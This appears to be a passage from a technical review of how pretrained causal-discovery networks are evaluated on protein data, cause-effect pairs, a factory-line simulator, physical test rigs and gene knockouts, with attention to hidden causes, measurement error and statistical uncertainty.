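Across the first seven methods, the correlation between the synthetic average and the Sachs score is 0.01. However, the seven Sachs scores span only 5.3 points. For a method that outputs a single graph, each additional true arrow raises the AUROC by 2.6 points, so this span equals a difference of about two arrows. With so little variation in the Sachs scores, the correlation could be near zero even if the relationship were strong.

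The gap between PC and AVICI is just as uncertain. Treating the 19 arrows as an independent sample gives AVICI's AUROC a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the 4.8 points by which it trails PC. AVICI has the higher AUPRC, at 31.6 against 30.1. PC does return the more useful graph, with 8 of its 16 arrows correct, compared with 3 of 7 for AVICI. AVICI seems to rank the possible arrows about as well as PC but gives few of them a probability above 0.5.

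The fall from 97.8 to 62.3 also combines the effects of a harder task and a failure to generalise. Training a second network on protein data would separate the two effects, but this would take thousands of protein tables with known graphs, which nobody has. AVICI may have missed arrows that a better-trained network would find, or the 853 rows may contain little information about those arrows.

SynTReN can't substitute for measured data, because it is itself a simulator. AVICI's score of 65.4 on it therefore reflects another shift between generators, though it is higher than the score of any method that needs no training. Some of the other entries look odd, including those for GES, which imply that it predicted 120 arrows and got one right, where random guessing would get about six. Either GES systematically reverses arrows on this kind of data, or the evaluation swapped the rows and columns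 of its output.

Test-time training, which fits a new training set to each table, has the best protein score, but that score depends heavily on the settings. The AUROC is 58.6 when the search starts from a random graph and takes 2,000 steps, 71.9 with 5,000 steps, and 78.9 when it starts from the NOTEARS graph and takes 2,000. Removing the penalty on the number of arrows lowers the 78.9 to 63.5. Deng and colleagues argue that a longer search makes up for a poor start. They may be right, but the search is random and they report one score per setting, so the improvement from 58.6 to 71.9 could be partly luck. Ten runs per setting would have shown whether it was, at about half an hour for each of the shorter runs. A scientist without a reference graph also couldn't tell which setting to trust.

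### Other scores on measured data

The 2022 AVICI networks had no clear advantage on the proteins either. Without intervention labels, the network trained on Fourier mechanisms had an F1 of 0.276 and the linear one had 0.143. With the labels, the scores were 0.267 and 0.250. Most other methods were between 0.25 and 0.30, while GraN-DAG reached 0.473. An empty graph has a Hamming distance of 17, and only three of the twelve entries did better. DCDI had a distance of 15, and GraN-DAG and the Fourier network with intervention labels both had 16. Lorch and colleagues called the results "not very conclusive".

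Four years later, the scores in *DAG-FM* are only slightly more informative. DAG-FM has an F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.33 for both FoundCause and TabCausal. Of the arrows each method predicts, DAG-FM gets 7 of 13 right, FoundCause 5 of 10 and TabCausal 6 of 16. AVICI and CauScale ran out of memory on the 7,466 rows, so their accuracy was not measured here, although the team could have tested them on a subset of the rows.

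The Tübingen collection is better evidence because it contains many separate problems. Each is a pair of measured variables, one of which is known to cause the other, and the model must identify the cause. *FoundCause* reports that its model of the same name gets 78 of 102 pairs right, CDFM 69, TabCausal 67 and AVICI 56. The standard error is between four and five pairs, so guessing could plausibly explain AVICI's result but not FoundCause's.

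Some pairs come from the same source, though, so the benchmark has weights that count them less. With these weights, FoundCause's accuracy falls from 76.5 to 68.4 percent and CDFM's from 67.6 to 57.4. SLOPPY, an older method made for pairs, reaches 69.8. The three newer networks all trained on broader simulations than AVICI did, which may be why they do better. But Arrow, another recent pretrained network, gets only 51 pairs right. Breadth of training is also not the only difference, since FoundCause receives ready-made measures of asymmetry between the two variables.

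### What graph, mechanism and noise leave out

A generator can vary its graphs, functions and noise widely and still produce only tables in which every common cause has a column, no effect influences its cause, and no value has measurement error. Measured tables often violate all three assumptions.

A hidden common cause can mislead even a perfectly trained network. Let an unmeasured variable *H* with variance 1 affect both *A* and *B*:

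$$A = H + N_A, \qquad B = H + N_B$$

If both noise variances are 1, *A* and *B* each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The model $B = 0.5A + N$, with a noise variance of 1.5, gives the same values, so with Gaussian noise the two models produce identically distributed data. A network trained on a generator that never hides a variable learns to treat correlated variables as connected, either directly or through other columns. Given only *A* and *B*, it will predict with high confidence an arrow that doesn't exist, and more training on the same generator will only increase that confidence.

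Peng and colleagues tested CauScale with hidden variables. They took graphs with 100 variables and 400 arrows and removed the data columns for the variables with the most outgoing arrows, since these are the strongest common causes. On linear data, the AUPRC stayed above 97 with up to eight variables hidden. With 64 hidden, performance fell substantially for every type of mechanism.

The result for eight hidden variables is encouraging, but it may depend on interventions, which supply nearly all the rows in CauScale's main tests at this size. If interventions also supply most of the rows here, the network could often rule out a false arrow from *A* to *B* because setting *A* leaves *B* unchanged, which is evidence that passive observations don't provide.

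The scoring also makes the drop with 64 hidden variables hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues compare the prediction with the original arrows between visible variables. If *A* affects *B* only through a hidden *M*, there is no original arrow from *A* to *B*, so predicting $A \to B$ counts as an error. *FoundCause* would count it as correct, because *A* is a direct cause of *B* among the visible variables. With two thirds of the variables hidden, there must be many such cases.

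Training a network to report hidden causes doesn't necessarily improve the arrows it predicts. FoundCause retrained without the component that predicts hidden causes had an average F1 for arrows of 0.571 on its 14 test datasets, compared with 0.531 for the version with it. Each version was trained only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

Measurement error creates false arrows in another way. Take the chain $A \to M \to B$ with weights and noise variances of 1. Once *M* is known, *A* gives no further information about *B*. If the instrument adds an error with variance 2 to *M*, the correlation between *A* and *B* after accounting for the measured *M* rises from zero to 0.41, which looks like a direct effect. The instrument's error changes only the recorded value of *M*, whereas noise in a structural causal model passes from a variable to its effects. Of the AVICI networks, only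 the gene-network one was trained on data with errors of this kind.

Selection affects which rows a table contains. If a hospital admits only people who have at least one of two unrelated diseases, any patient without one must have the other, so the two diseases are negatively correlated among its patients. Selection can also affect single entries, for example if a laboratory repeats only the tests that look abnormal. In *FoundCause*'s tests with missing entries, the model kept the best average on all four scores when 10 percent were missing at random. At 30 percent it led on only two, and it lost more accuracy when selection determined which entries were missing.

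Measured datasets can also mix data types. A patient table may contain blood pressure, sex and a pain rating from 1 to 5, and a function with added noise can't produce sex or the pain rating without a further rule that turns numbers into categories.

Researchers could treat each of these departures as another factor in a shift test, but a more practical first step is to hide a few columns or add measurement error in both the shifted and unshifted tables.

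### Data fitted to an assembly line

Semi-synthetic data are a compromise between a simulator and measurements. Göbler, Windisch and colleagues (2023), in *causalAssembly*, started from a factory line where machines press parts together and then deform the material around them to hold them in place. They had 98 measurements for each of 15,581 parts, from ten processes in five stations, and built their generator in three steps:

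1. Engineers drew the causal graph within each process from the physics.
2. Since later processes can't affect earlier ones, the order of the line fixed the direction of all arrows between processes. A regression with a penalty on the number of causes then chose which of these arrows to keep.
3. For each variable, a random forest learned its whole distribution given its parents. New data come from sampling the variables in causal order.

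The samples have realistic shapes and relationships, and they agree with the graph by construction. But this construction also removes any hidden common causes that affected the factory's own measurements. The generator therefore tests whether a method can handle realistic mechanisms and noise, but leaves out most of the other difficulties of measured data.

Göbler and colleagues ran several methods with default settings on standardised data, none of them a pretrained network. The results depended on how much of the production line they included. On the full line, with 5,000 rows, no method had a better Hamming distance than an empty graph, and PC and DirectLiNGAM did about as well as regression in a random order. On the third station alone, with 16 variables and 500 rows, most methods did better than random-order regression, and DirectLiNGAM did best on most scores.

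Using an algorithm to choose the arrows between processes risks circularity. In a separate experiment, the team ignored the engineers' knowledge and used a causal discovery method to draw the entire graph. In most cases, that method scored best on the resulting data. The team found no sign that their regression step made the arrows between processes easier to recover, but those arrows remain less certain than the ones within a process.

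This kind of generator would allow a cleaner test of learned predictors than the protein data. Researchers could fit the factory's graph twice, once with random forests and once with the Fourier functions and Gaussian noise from a network's training data. Since the graph is the same, any difference in the network's score would come from the mechanisms and noise. Replacing only the noise would then separate their effects.

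### A machine with a known graph

Physical test rigs provide measured data while avoiding the doubts about the reference graph. Causal chambers, which Juan Gamella and colleagues introduced, are computer-controlled devices that set and measure physical quantities. One is a tunnel with a light source and sensors. In its standard configuration, the graph has 38 variables and 57 arrows. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) uses eight of the tunnel's variables, for which the mechanisms are known as well as the graph. All effects are linear except one, in which the light intensity depends on the squared cosine of the difference between two angles.

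*DAG-FM* tests three pretrained networks on 10,000 rows from a chamber, using the 20 variables that actually vary. These are the F1 scores, next to those on DAG-FM's simulated tables and the proteins:

| Model | Simulated tables | Causal chamber | Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-FM | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| FoundCause | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| TabCausal | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

All three do about as well on the machine as on simulated tables, and much worse on the proteins, so measured data are not a single kind of shift. The machine is closer to a simulator than to a living cell in that none of its arrows are disputed and its computer sets many of the inputs, which hidden causes therefore can't affect. However, the scores come from one graph of each kind, and difficulty varies with graph density.

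Results for other pretrained models are mixed. Qiao and colleagues report strong results for CDFM on chamber data. They run the network separately on each experimental condition and average the probabilities, which avoids the pooling problem of the larger Sachs tables. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) uses a network pretrained for prediction on tabular data to judge how well candidate graphs fit. On a chamber graph with 20 variables, the method did better than DCDI but slightly worse than PC. The paper suggests that the network's training data don't match the relationships in the chamber.

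With a rig, researchers can also test one departure at a time on real measurements. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) tests methods that trace a fault to the variable where it began, using 52 faults in the light tunnel, first with the responsible variable in the table and then with its column removed. When the cause is visible, a method called RCG finds it every time, and the paper's own method scores 88 percent. When the cause is hidden, the methods have to name the variables it affects directly. RCG's score then drops by 50 points, while the paper's method scores 87 percent. The ranking reverses even though the machine, the faults and the remaining measurements are the same. Removing a column in the same way would also work for testing graph prediction and needs no new data.

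*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), which also uses a chamber, argues that "only a negative result is truly informative". A method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on complicated ones, but success guarantees little about its performance elsewhere. This argument holds for methods that claim to be general but is less convincing for specialised predictors, since one trained on simulated gene activity could fail on a light tunnel and still be useful to biologists.

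### Switching off genes

Nobody has a complete map of how genes affect one another, but laboratories can switch off one gene at a time and measure the others. Göbler and colleagues cite a large 2022 dataset of this kind among the real data available for testing. Researchers can use such experiments to check a predicted graph without a reference graph, as long as the check matches what switching off a gene reveals.

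Suppose the true graph is $A \to B \to C$. Switching off gene *A* changes both *B* and *C*, which also fits a wrong graph with the arrows $A \to B$ and $A \to C$. The experiment shows that *A* affects *C*, but not whether it does so directly. Switching off *B* distinguishes the two graphs, because *C* changes and the wrong graph has no path from *B* to *C*. To test direct arrows, researchers therefore need to knock out the genes in between. If switching off either of two genes changes the other, the system has a feedback loop, and every acyclic prediction contains at least one error.

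With 1,000 genes there are almost a million ordered pairs, so a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would report about 50,000 effects even if no gene affected any other. The test can also miss small real effects, so failing to detect a change is only weak evidence against an arrow.

Benchmark designers must also decide which knockouts to give the predictor. AVICI's gene-network model found few or no correct arrows from simulated observations alone and did much better when given knockouts of every gene. If the same knockouts were later used to score its predictions, it could score well just by reporting which genes changed. Withholding all the knockouts of some genes and scoring only the predicted effects of those genes would prevent this.
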